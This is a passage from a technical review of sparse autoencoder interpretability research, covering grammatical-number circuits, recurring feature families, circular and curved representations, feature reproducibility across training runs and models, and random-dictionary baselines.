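Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, examined a narrower concept feature by feature. Like Marks and colleagues, they studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, but they measured the connections between features directly. For a pair such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", they gave an early feature in the plural sentence its value from the singular one, then recorded a later feature:

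strength = (later feature after the swap − its plural value) / (its singular value − its plural value)

If the later feature is normally 4 in the plural sentence and 0 in the singular one, and the swap lowers it from 4 to 1, the strength is (1 − 4)/(0 − 4) = 0.75. In sentences with a relative clause, the average strength between an early feature that marks plural nouns and a late feature that promotes plural verbs was also 0.75.

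Some chains work by suppression. In one, a plural noun inhibits a feature that is usually active after singular nouns. That feature normally inhibits another feature that promotes plural verbs, so suppressing it allows the plural-verb feature to activate. Pythia copies the plural-verb feature onto every word of a relative clause, where it can cause mistakes. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the feature still reflects the plural "boys". Removing the feature at the last word made the model favour singular verbs more strongly.

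Gradients missed some important features. For sentences of this kind, Solinsky and Pakhomov searched the 60 features with the strongest gradients and found only one of three early features that had strong effects when changed fully. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found more number features only by testing every entry in a dictionary of the token embeddings. This agrees with Marks and colleagues' finding that gradient estimates are least accurate near the start of a model.

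Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers increased its activation, but Pythia does not use it for agreement across the relative clause. In ordinary runs, its activity followed the number of the noun inside the clause, not the number of the main subject. If the researchers had only steered the feature, they would have wrongly concluded that it was part of the agreement circuit.

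Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained dictionaries directly on query and key vectors, but got no useful result. They took one attention head that carried information about grammatical number and removed the features of its query vector one at a time. About 11.0% of these removals at least halved the connection between the plural noun and the plural verb, compared with 11.6% of removals of random directions. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the refusal feature came from a dictionary of the model's wider activations.

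The number of features that mark plural nouns varied between models. The strengths below measure how far removing a feature's plural marking shifts the choice of verb towards the singular, in sentences with a relative clause:

| Model | Features with a strength of at least 0.2 | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.64, 0.55, 0.53, 0.53, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.56, 0.34, 0.22 |
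| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.46, 0.21 |

Gemma and Llama each had one feature that was the strongest in all three kinds of sentence tested. Pythia had several features of similar strength, and some responded more to certain kinds of noun. One responded most to words for people and another to words for objects.

But the strengths of Pythia's eight features add up to 3.6. If each feature handled its own nouns and the effects simply added up, the total could not be much more than 1, so the features can't each do a separate share of the work. Their directions probably overlap, so that removing one feature also removes part of what the others represent. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their dictionaries split some single features into several, because certain pairs had nearly identical connections to everything later in the model. A group of features in a circuit diagram may therefore be several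 parts working together, or one part that was split in the dictionary.

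## Which kinds of role recur across features?

Features for grammatical number recur in small and large models, as do several other kinds of feature. Some fire on a word in a particular context. Others promote or suppress a group of output tokens, track position in the text, or respond to the same thing in many languages. Researchers define some of these families by what activates a feature and others by what the feature changes, so the evidence for a computational role differs a lot between families.

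### A word in a particular context

A token-in-context feature fires on one word, but only in some kinds of text. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists a likely example in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A language model labelled this feature as "the" in passages about mathematical properties or equations. To qualify, the feature must fire on "the" in mathematics and stay inactive on "the" elsewhere. The catalogue's passages for this feature all come from a mathematics dataset, so a feature that fired on every "the" might get the same label.

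Common words can have many features. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists at least 15 in one layer of a public dictionary that fire specifically on "the". These could mark 15 contexts that later layers distinguish, or the dictionary could be dividing the word more finely than any later layer does. Ameisen and colleagues' three features for "Digital" all promoted the same later features, so they are an example of the second possibility.

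The causal evidence for this family is weak. When Cho and colleagues removed features for single words, most effects on the logits were tiny. Showing that the context matters would also require comparing the effects of two features for the same word.

### Groups of output tokens

Near the end of a model, many features promote tokens that look alike. Sun and colleagues applied the logit lens to the features in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. They called a feature an alphabet feature if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promoted most, or of the 100 it suppressed most, began with the same character. They found 114 of these in the layer. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens began with R. Another, active on 0.6% of tokens, had top tokens such as "Br" and "bra".

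Only a normalisation step and the output vectors come after the last layer, so the weights nearly determine how a feature in that layer changes the logits. The weights are therefore good evidence that the feature affects the output. It is less clear which behaviour depends on the feature, because raising the logits of all words beginning with R by the same amount, for example, doesn't help the model choose among those words.

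Other features promote a token because of a pattern earlier in the text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes hundreds of "induction" features in attention layers, each promoting one token. If "board" followed "skate" earlier in a text and "skate" appears again, the "board" feature fires.

### Position and sentence boundaries

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on a more compact SAE design, gives two examples of boundary features. One fires mostly on full stops and line breaks. The other fires on many different tokens at the start of a sentence, including "In", "M" and "package".

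The paper distinguishes the two features by entropy, which is low when a feature's tokens or positions take only a few values. The first feature's tokens have an entropy of 1.45 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about three tokens. The second feature's tokens have 6.32 bits, equivalent to about 80 tokens, but its positions vary little, so position explains it better than any list of words would.

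Sun and colleagues also looked for features that track distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They correlated each distance with how far the activation extended along a feature's decoder direction, and counted a feature if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4, which is a fairly loose standard. Features that track position in a sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. The paragraph features were unaffected by line breaks added only as formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks.

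This evidence is correlational. A model could use the distance from the last full stop to predict the next one, but showing that it does would require changing the feature and checking whether sentences still end in sensible places.

### Features across languages

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured how often each of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B fires in each of 15 languages. They kept features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in at least one language. They then assigned each feature to every language in which its firing rate was at least half its highest rate.

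Suppose a feature fires on 40% of German tokens, 25% of French tokens and 5% of Thai tokens. The cut-off is 20%, so German and French share the feature. If the French rate were 15%, the feature would count as specific to German.

By this test, 540 features were specific to one language, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues think this supports the view that early layers convert different languages into a common representation, which late layers convert back. The placement fits that view, but a punctuation feature could also fire often in 15 languages without representing any shared meaning.

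Suppressing all of a language's features at once, in every layer, made the model worse at predicting that language and had relatively little effect on the others, though English behaved differently. Amplifying the features could make the model write in the chosen language, but stronger amplification also produced more incoherent text. These results are good evidence about the role of each group of features, but they do not isolate the role of any one feature.

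*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested single features. The researchers trained classifiers to detect concepts such as gender and tense from the middle layer of two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They then found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. The overlap between languages reached 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

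Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%, nearly as much. But these figures describe the classifiers, which may depend on information that the model doesn't use.

In the translation experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model itself by clamping one feature while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Clamping a tense feature, for instance, should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. Clamping a single feature was often enough to change the intended concept, and it usually left other grammatical concepts unchanged, but for some concepts it often failed. The researchers had to tune the clamping strength for each concept and language, typically to values beyond any found in ordinary text.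 Some features that strongly affected a classifier had no similar effect on the model's output.

### Features that are active on much of the text

Dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, are hard to label, and researchers suspected they were a by-product of training.

Sun and colleagues tested this suspicion on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. They found the subspace that the dense features span, set that part of every activation to zero, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features. The dictionary trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense features than the original or the control, and the result held for two dictionary sizes.

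So the dense signal is in the model's activations, and dense features are not something training would produce from any data. The test doesn't show that the model uses the signal. It also doesn't show that each dense feature is a separate part, because any other set of directions spanning the same subspace would pass too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they found may not line up with the model's own.

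Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so a signal that takes both positive and negative values along a direction needs two features. The researchers scored pairs of features by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, so two cosines of −0.95 give a score of 0.90. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9. Each of these pairs probably represents a single variable.

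Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six categories:

| Category | Defining test | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Tracks the distance from a boundary in the text | Correlation |
| Context-binding | Stays active over long passages and switches with the topic | Steering moves the text towards the topic |
| Nullspace | The encoder direction lies partly where output vectors have little extent | Removing some of them changes how spread out the predictions are |
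| Alphabet | Top tokens share a first letter | Output weights |
| Meaningful-word | Fires on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Correlation |
| PCA | Matches the direction in which activations vary most | None from the match itself |

In the last layer, nullspace features made up 40% of the dense features and alphabet features 20%. Position and meaningful-word features were more common in early layers, and context-binding features in middle layers. This broadly agrees with the depth profiles that Liu and Deng derived from the weights. Across the whole model, though, the categories cover less than half of the dense features.

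### Several features for one quantity

A single direction suits something that can be more or less present, but it suits days of the week less well because they form a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, one group placed the seven weekdays in order around a circle. Other groups of features did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century.

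If Monday is at (1, 0) on a unit circle and each following day is about 51° further around, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). A feature that depends only on the first coordinate cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no shift or rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A representation of latitude and longitude could split into independent parts, and one of dog breeds into parts that are never active together. In practice, they scored how close each group came to splitting in either way.

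To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the weekday's token, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. Moving Monday to Friday, for example, should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the SAE group also worked, leaving the new answer's logit about 2.0 above the old one's, compared with 2.6 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts.

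As in the swap of Texas for California, the edit shifted the output towards a specific answer that the experimenters had predicted, so later layers evidently get the day from this plane. But the result doesn't show that the model calculates by moving around the circle.

Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models, apparently does not use the circle to do the sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it handles "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that carries the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. In one layer, 28 neurons do much of the adding, and removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The circle was present at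 the month's own token, but at the token where the model did the sum, it appeared reliably only several layers later.

Positions between the days on the circle also seem to mean little. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, as though the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with at least 44° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by at most about a minute, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

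When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. That makes the weekdays more like the dog breeds, except that all seven days lie in one plane.

A dictionary can represent such a circle in more than one way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish capture, where a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape, from tiling, where different features cover different regions. Four features along the positive and negative axes would capture the circle for the days of the week. Tuesday would then be 0.62 of one feature plus 0.78 of another, giving an L1 penalty of 1.40. With one feature for each day, the penalty would be 1, so it favours tiling.

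In the four-feature version, removing the feature for the positive second axis turns Tuesday into (0.62, 0), which points towards Monday. Removing it from Wednesday leaves (−0.22, 0), which points between Thursday and Friday. The feature has an exact role as a coordinate, but no label about days would describe it.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and rebuilt the representations of years, colours, temperatures and other quantities from a growing number of features. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions, so each quantity is spread across many partly redundant features. For years, some features fired on a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

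For such quantities, the role belongs to the group of features, so removing or amplifying one feature tests only part of it. Bhalla and colleagues think this helps explain why steering with single features is often unreliable. They may be right, but poor labels and steering too strongly can cause the same failures.

Even finding which features belong to a group is difficult. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, grouping features by the similarity of their decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to put the right ones together. Grouping them using statistics on which features fire together worked better.

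Character counts are a better candidate than weekdays for a gradually varying quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line along a curve, which a family of features divides into sections. Attention heads then transform the curve to estimate the distance to the edge. The researchers supported this account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the count. Each feature still has a role that can be described, but explaining the computation requires considering the whole curve.

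It is unclear how many features belong to such groups. Of the 1,000 groups that Engels and colleagues scored in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th as candidates for irreducible representations. They found few other interpretable groups and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them. Much of the dictionary may still consist of single directions that each have one role, but researchers can't assume this of any particular feature.

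### How much of a dictionary do these families cover?

The published counts can't be added together to give a share of a whole dictionary, because they come from different models and the families overlap. The strictest definitions give very small shares. Cho and colleagues report that 1.48% of features in GPT-2 small are single-token features, but they divided a count from all 12 layers by the size of one layer's dictionary. Dividing by the total for all 12 layers gives 0.12%. The 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B are about 0.03% of the total, although the test excluded any feature that fires on less than a tenth of a language's tokens, such as one for German legal terms.

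Looser measures give much larger shares. More than 80% of features seemed interpretable in many of the attention layers that *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examined. The features were sampled at random, but each sample contained only 30, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. A feature can also be interpretable without belonging to any of these families.

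The way researchers choose features can make a role seem more or less common than it is. Ma and colleagues found that 30% to 78% of features, depending on the configuration, got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. But the features had been ranked by how well they separated reasoning from other text, so the share might be quite different in a random sample.

Memorable examples have the opposite effect. Andrylie and colleagues describe Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, but a search through two million features will find some striking ones even if most are dull. Selecting the most striking passages for a single feature can also mislead. One feature classified as specific to Japanese was strongly active on fragments of Bulgarian words.

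## Is the same feature found again in another training run or another model?

Token, position and grammar features appear in many dictionaries, but a particular feature may not reappear in another run. Researchers start training each dictionary from random numbers unrelated to the language model. If a feature is one of the model's own parts, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should also contain it. A feature that appears in only one run may still help reconstruct activations, but it partly reflects chance in that run's training.

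A feature that reappears in a second training run may still reflect a distortion caused by the text, loss or number of features, because both runs use the same ones.

### Matching two dictionaries

Dictionaries have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,041 in the next. Researchers usually look for the counterpart by comparing decoder directions. Suppose two runs learn three features each, with these cosine similarities:

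| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The simplest rule matches each A feature to its nearest B feature. All three similarities exceed 0.7, a common cut-off, and they average 0.88. But the rule matches both A1 and A2 to B1, and leaves B2 without a match.

A one-to-one assignment avoids this. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, so only two of the three pairs pass the cut-off.

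Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turn this assignment into a score for the whole dictionary, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible value of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here bᵢ is the partner of aᵢ, n is the number of features, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings. The toy dictionaries score (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90)/3 = 0.75. The absolute value makes two opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though features that write in opposite directions would have opposite effects.

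### How many features reappear?

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. They matched the features in each pair one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared.

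In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42% of about 33,000 features. With nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some features without a counterpart had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865, but the feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So a high label score does not show that a feature will reappear in another run.

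Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained seven kinds of dictionary with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, and the TopK dictionaries reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is a share of features and the other is an average. For example, if 70% of pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the other 30% had 0.45, the average would be 0.80, even though 30% of the features would have no real counterpart.

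The choice of measure explains only part of the gap. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so they probably had more good matches than the Pythia dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues chose the settings for each design that gave the highest PW-MCC. They also used smaller dictionaries and trained them on the residual stream instead of an MLP layer. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training.

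Individual features also differ widely from the average. Song and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. They offer an explanation based on artificial data in which some concepts are much more common than others. When a dictionary has too few features for all the concepts, a disproportionate share of them represent the common ones, and each run covers the rare ones differently.

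### What distinguishes the features that reappear?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. All 96 runs sampled the same activations in the same order. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The reappearance rate is that count divided by 95, so a feature found in 76 of the other dictionaries has a rate of 0.8.

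The average rate was about 0.75. The researchers call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. In their comparison of dictionary designs, 52% of the features in this setup were stable and 10% were unstable, which leaves 38% in between. (Nearest matching and one-to-one assignment picked out nearly the same matched features.)

Gerasimov and colleagues compared how much the two groups matter by removing either N random stable features or 4N random unstable ones from the reconstruction. They then replaced the model's activation with the reconstruction and measured the next-token loss. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the unstable groups had more activations in total. Removing them still barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Removing the stable features lowered the explained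 variance and raised the loss much more. The paper plots these effects as curves and doesn't give a single ratio.

So most of what a dictionary contributes to reconstruction and prediction comes from features that another run would also find. Part of the gap may arise because stable features reach higher activations, and the comparison did not match features on activation strength. The training loss also rewards good reconstruction, so we would expect every run to find the directions that contribute most to it. The experiment removed features in groups, so it does not show that each stable feature has its own role.

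Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of labels. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. For example, one unstable feature fired on words beginning with "Tor", and one stable feature fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its label alone in 88 of 100 cases.

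An unstable feature may still reflect real structure, because different runs can find the right region of activation space but divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs recovered similar planes.

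In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied a similar region in each run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one dictionary worked about equally well on another. But the region was much bigger than a plane. Its effective dimension, which measures how evenly the directions spread out, was 59% to 65% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The researchers acknowledge that their mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

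The design of the dictionary also affects stability:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The most stable design reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK dictionaries. Song and colleagues instead found TopK the most consistent, partly because many rare features in their ReLU dictionaries had poor matches. The ranking seems to depend on details of training that none of these studies isolates.

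Longer training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share in the main setup levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The effect of dictionary size varied with the model. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share at layer 7 fell from 8.0% to 5.1% in GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, the share did not exceed 4.2% at any layer or dictionary size tested.

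One remedy is to combine training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the combined dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. During that training, some features moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

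All these measures compare directions or labels. Li found in image models that removing a feature can have a different effect from removing its closest match in another run, so features that match in direction may have different roles.

### Splitting and absorption

A feature can also reappear in every run because it lowers the training loss. Feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several as the dictionary grows, illustrates this. Bricken and colleagues found a feature in a small dictionary that fired on base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of characters. Larger dictionaries had separate features for letters in base64, digits in base64 and base64 that encodes ASCII text.

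A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the model represents base64 with a direction b and digits with a perpendicular direction s, both of length 1. The activation on a digit in a base64 string is then b + s. If a dictionary has separate features for b and s, the L1 penalty is 2. A single feature along b + s reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. If every base64 token is either a letter or a digit, one combined feature for each covers them all, and the dictionary has no general base64 feature even if the model uses b.

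Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives this from a condition that the features of any optimal dictionary must meet. For two features with activations f₁ and f₂, each of which is sometimes zero, the condition reduces to this:

−cos θ must lie within the range of (f₂ − m₂)/m₂ on inputs where f₁ = 0

Here θ is the angle between the two decoder directions and m₂ is the average of f₂. Suppose feature 1 is base64 and feature 2 is digits in base64. Feature 2 never fires without feature 1, so f₂ is zero whenever f₁ is, and the expression always equals −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so both features must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general feature and a distinct feature that fires only when the general one does.

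Splitting is therefore not evidence against a hierarchy of concepts in the model. Using a large enough dictionary would not produce a final list of features either. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary widens, its categories keep getting finer until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature.

In feature absorption, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose give an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which a feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a specific "lion" feature is active there. As before, the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature carries both pieces of information than when two do. Absorption could mislead an ablation experiment. Removing the L feature would have no effect on "lion", even if the model was using the first letter, because the "lion" feature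 would still carry that information.

The theory assumes an L1 penalty and the best possible code for each activation, which the encoder of a real SAE may not find. Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions on their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them on less similar data.

Interpretability researchers call units canonical if they are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not canonical, because they change with the size of the dictionary. They also trained a second SAE on the features of the first, which broke them down into more specific ones. A feature such as "digits in base64" may still affect the model's output, but what the feature includes depends partly on the researcher's choice of dictionary.

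### Comparing different models

Two models can have residual streams of different sizes, so their decoder directions may not have the same number of coordinates. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text. This requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

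They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly, using two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA looks for combinations of coordinates in each space that correlate well across the pairs. SVCCA gave 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The other measure, which correlates the distances between features in one model with those in the other, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero.

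These scores apply to a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. The correlations for the Gemma models came from 22,500 tokens, and a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice in that sample.

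McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, objects that even similar models may represent the same information in different coordinates. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70M, each trained from a different random start. A dictionary from one copy mostly failed to reconstruct the activations of another, and from the second layer onwards it did worse than always predicting the average activation. After McCann fitted a rotation to align the two sets of activations, the same dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

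McCann also argues that these rotations look completely random, but this is hard to reconcile with another result in the same work, and McCann does not explain the conflict. Before any rotation, decoder directions from different copies had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. The closest of several thousand unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.2.

Features might match partly because their dictionaries shared a random start, so this needs to be ruled out. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in the GemmaScope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this inflated the matches another group reported between neighbouring layers.

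The rotation objection is a reason not to compare raw coordinates, but the models could still have the same features. Rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting every weight that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model computing the same function (leaving aside some details of normalisation). Each feature would keep its role, although its direction would change.

Translating activations between models of different sizes usually takes a more general map than a rotation. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted a matrix and a constant for models in the same family. Dictionaries moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B this way left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. Directions that steer the smaller model towards answering in a given language worked well in the larger model for some languages and poorly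 for others.

### The same concept or the same role?

Two models could have features for the same concept and use them differently. The best evidence on this comes from *SharedSAE* (2026), in which Ognev, Vasson and colleagues trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did.

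The training favors shared features, because it often forces the models to select the same features and requires each model's code to help reconstruct the others' activations. The result shows that one dictionary can serve all four models, but not that the same features would be found in each model separately.

The researchers then scored each feature's label separately in every model and correlated the scores between models. Three scores measure how well the label fits the text that activates the feature. A fourth, faithfulness, measures whether changing the feature moves the output towards the labelled concept. They also compared the input and output scores that Arad and colleagues use to choose features for steering.

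| Score compared between models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Clarity of the label | 0.93 |
| Response to the labelled concept | 0.92 |
| Purity, or how rarely the feature fires on other text | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 |
| Input score | 0.52 |
| Output score | 0.48 |

With another way of choosing labels, the correlation for faithfulness was 0.46. So how well a feature's label fits the text is closely correlated across the models, but how well the feature steers output towards its label is much less so. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the features are only partly aligned in function.

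Measurement noise would also lower the correlations, so the lower values don't necessarily mean that the features have different roles. If half the variation in each model's faithfulness scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.45. Repeating the steering tests within one model would show how much of the gap noise can explain. The researchers also found that amplifying the same feature shifted all four models towards the same concept, though amplifying features that only detect particular tokens never steered the models.

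Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained adapters that translate each model's activations into a common space, then trained one shared SAE there with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. For the same text, the number of features active in both of two models divided by the number active in either was 0.59 to 0.61, against about 0.001 by chance. A ratio of 0.6 means that the two models shared 24 of their 32 active features.

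The method also accounts for part of this agreement. The adapters are trained to place matching texts close together in the common space, and an SAE will assign similar features to nearby points. Kim and colleagues also kept only models that had passed a compatibility test with a reference model. The retained models found the matching text at least 90% of the time, and the rejected ones at most 5%.

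In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues took the activation at the last token halfway through one model, translated it, and let the upper half of a second model finish the prediction. The result matched the second model's usual next token in 72% to 88% of cases, always more often than the two models normally agreed. The upper layers could use the other model's activation, but they produced their own model's answer from it. For example, when Qwen's upper layers continued from Llama's activation on a prompt about the model's identity, the output identified the model as Qwen.

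Researchers can show that a role recurs by intervening on features in each model separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this for grammatical number and found that the role recurred in Pythia, Gemma and Llama, although the models differed in how many features were involved.

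## Do trained dictionaries beat random ones and simpler methods?

Finding the same role in several models means little if the test for it would pass anything, so researchers also run the test on a control that should fail. Most of the experiments described so far used other features or random directions as controls, which show whether one feature matters more than another. Testing whether training the dictionary achieved anything requires a control for the whole dictionary.

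For example, suppose a researcher wants a feature that detects French and tests 73,728 features on 100 sentences, half of them French. If every feature were pure noise, the best would still be right about 70% of the time on those sentences, but it would fall to 50% on new ones. The best feature in a dictionary of random directions, however, can stay above 50% on new sentences, because it is computed from a trained model's activations, which contain information about the language. Only a comparison with a random dictionary shows how much training a dictionary contributes to an accuracy of 70%.

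### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such controls by restricting part of an SAE and training the rest:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature writes a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only when the feature is active.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature reads a fixed random direction, and training adjusts what it writes.
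- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

According to their abstract, these baselines match trained SAEs on three tests. The interpretability test uses the detection score of a feature's label (0.87 for the baselines, 0.90 for trained SAEs). Sparse probing measures the accuracy of the single feature that best separates two kinds of text (0.69 against 0.72). The causal editing test, RAVEL, swaps feature values between, say, Paris and Tokyo (0.73 against 0.72).

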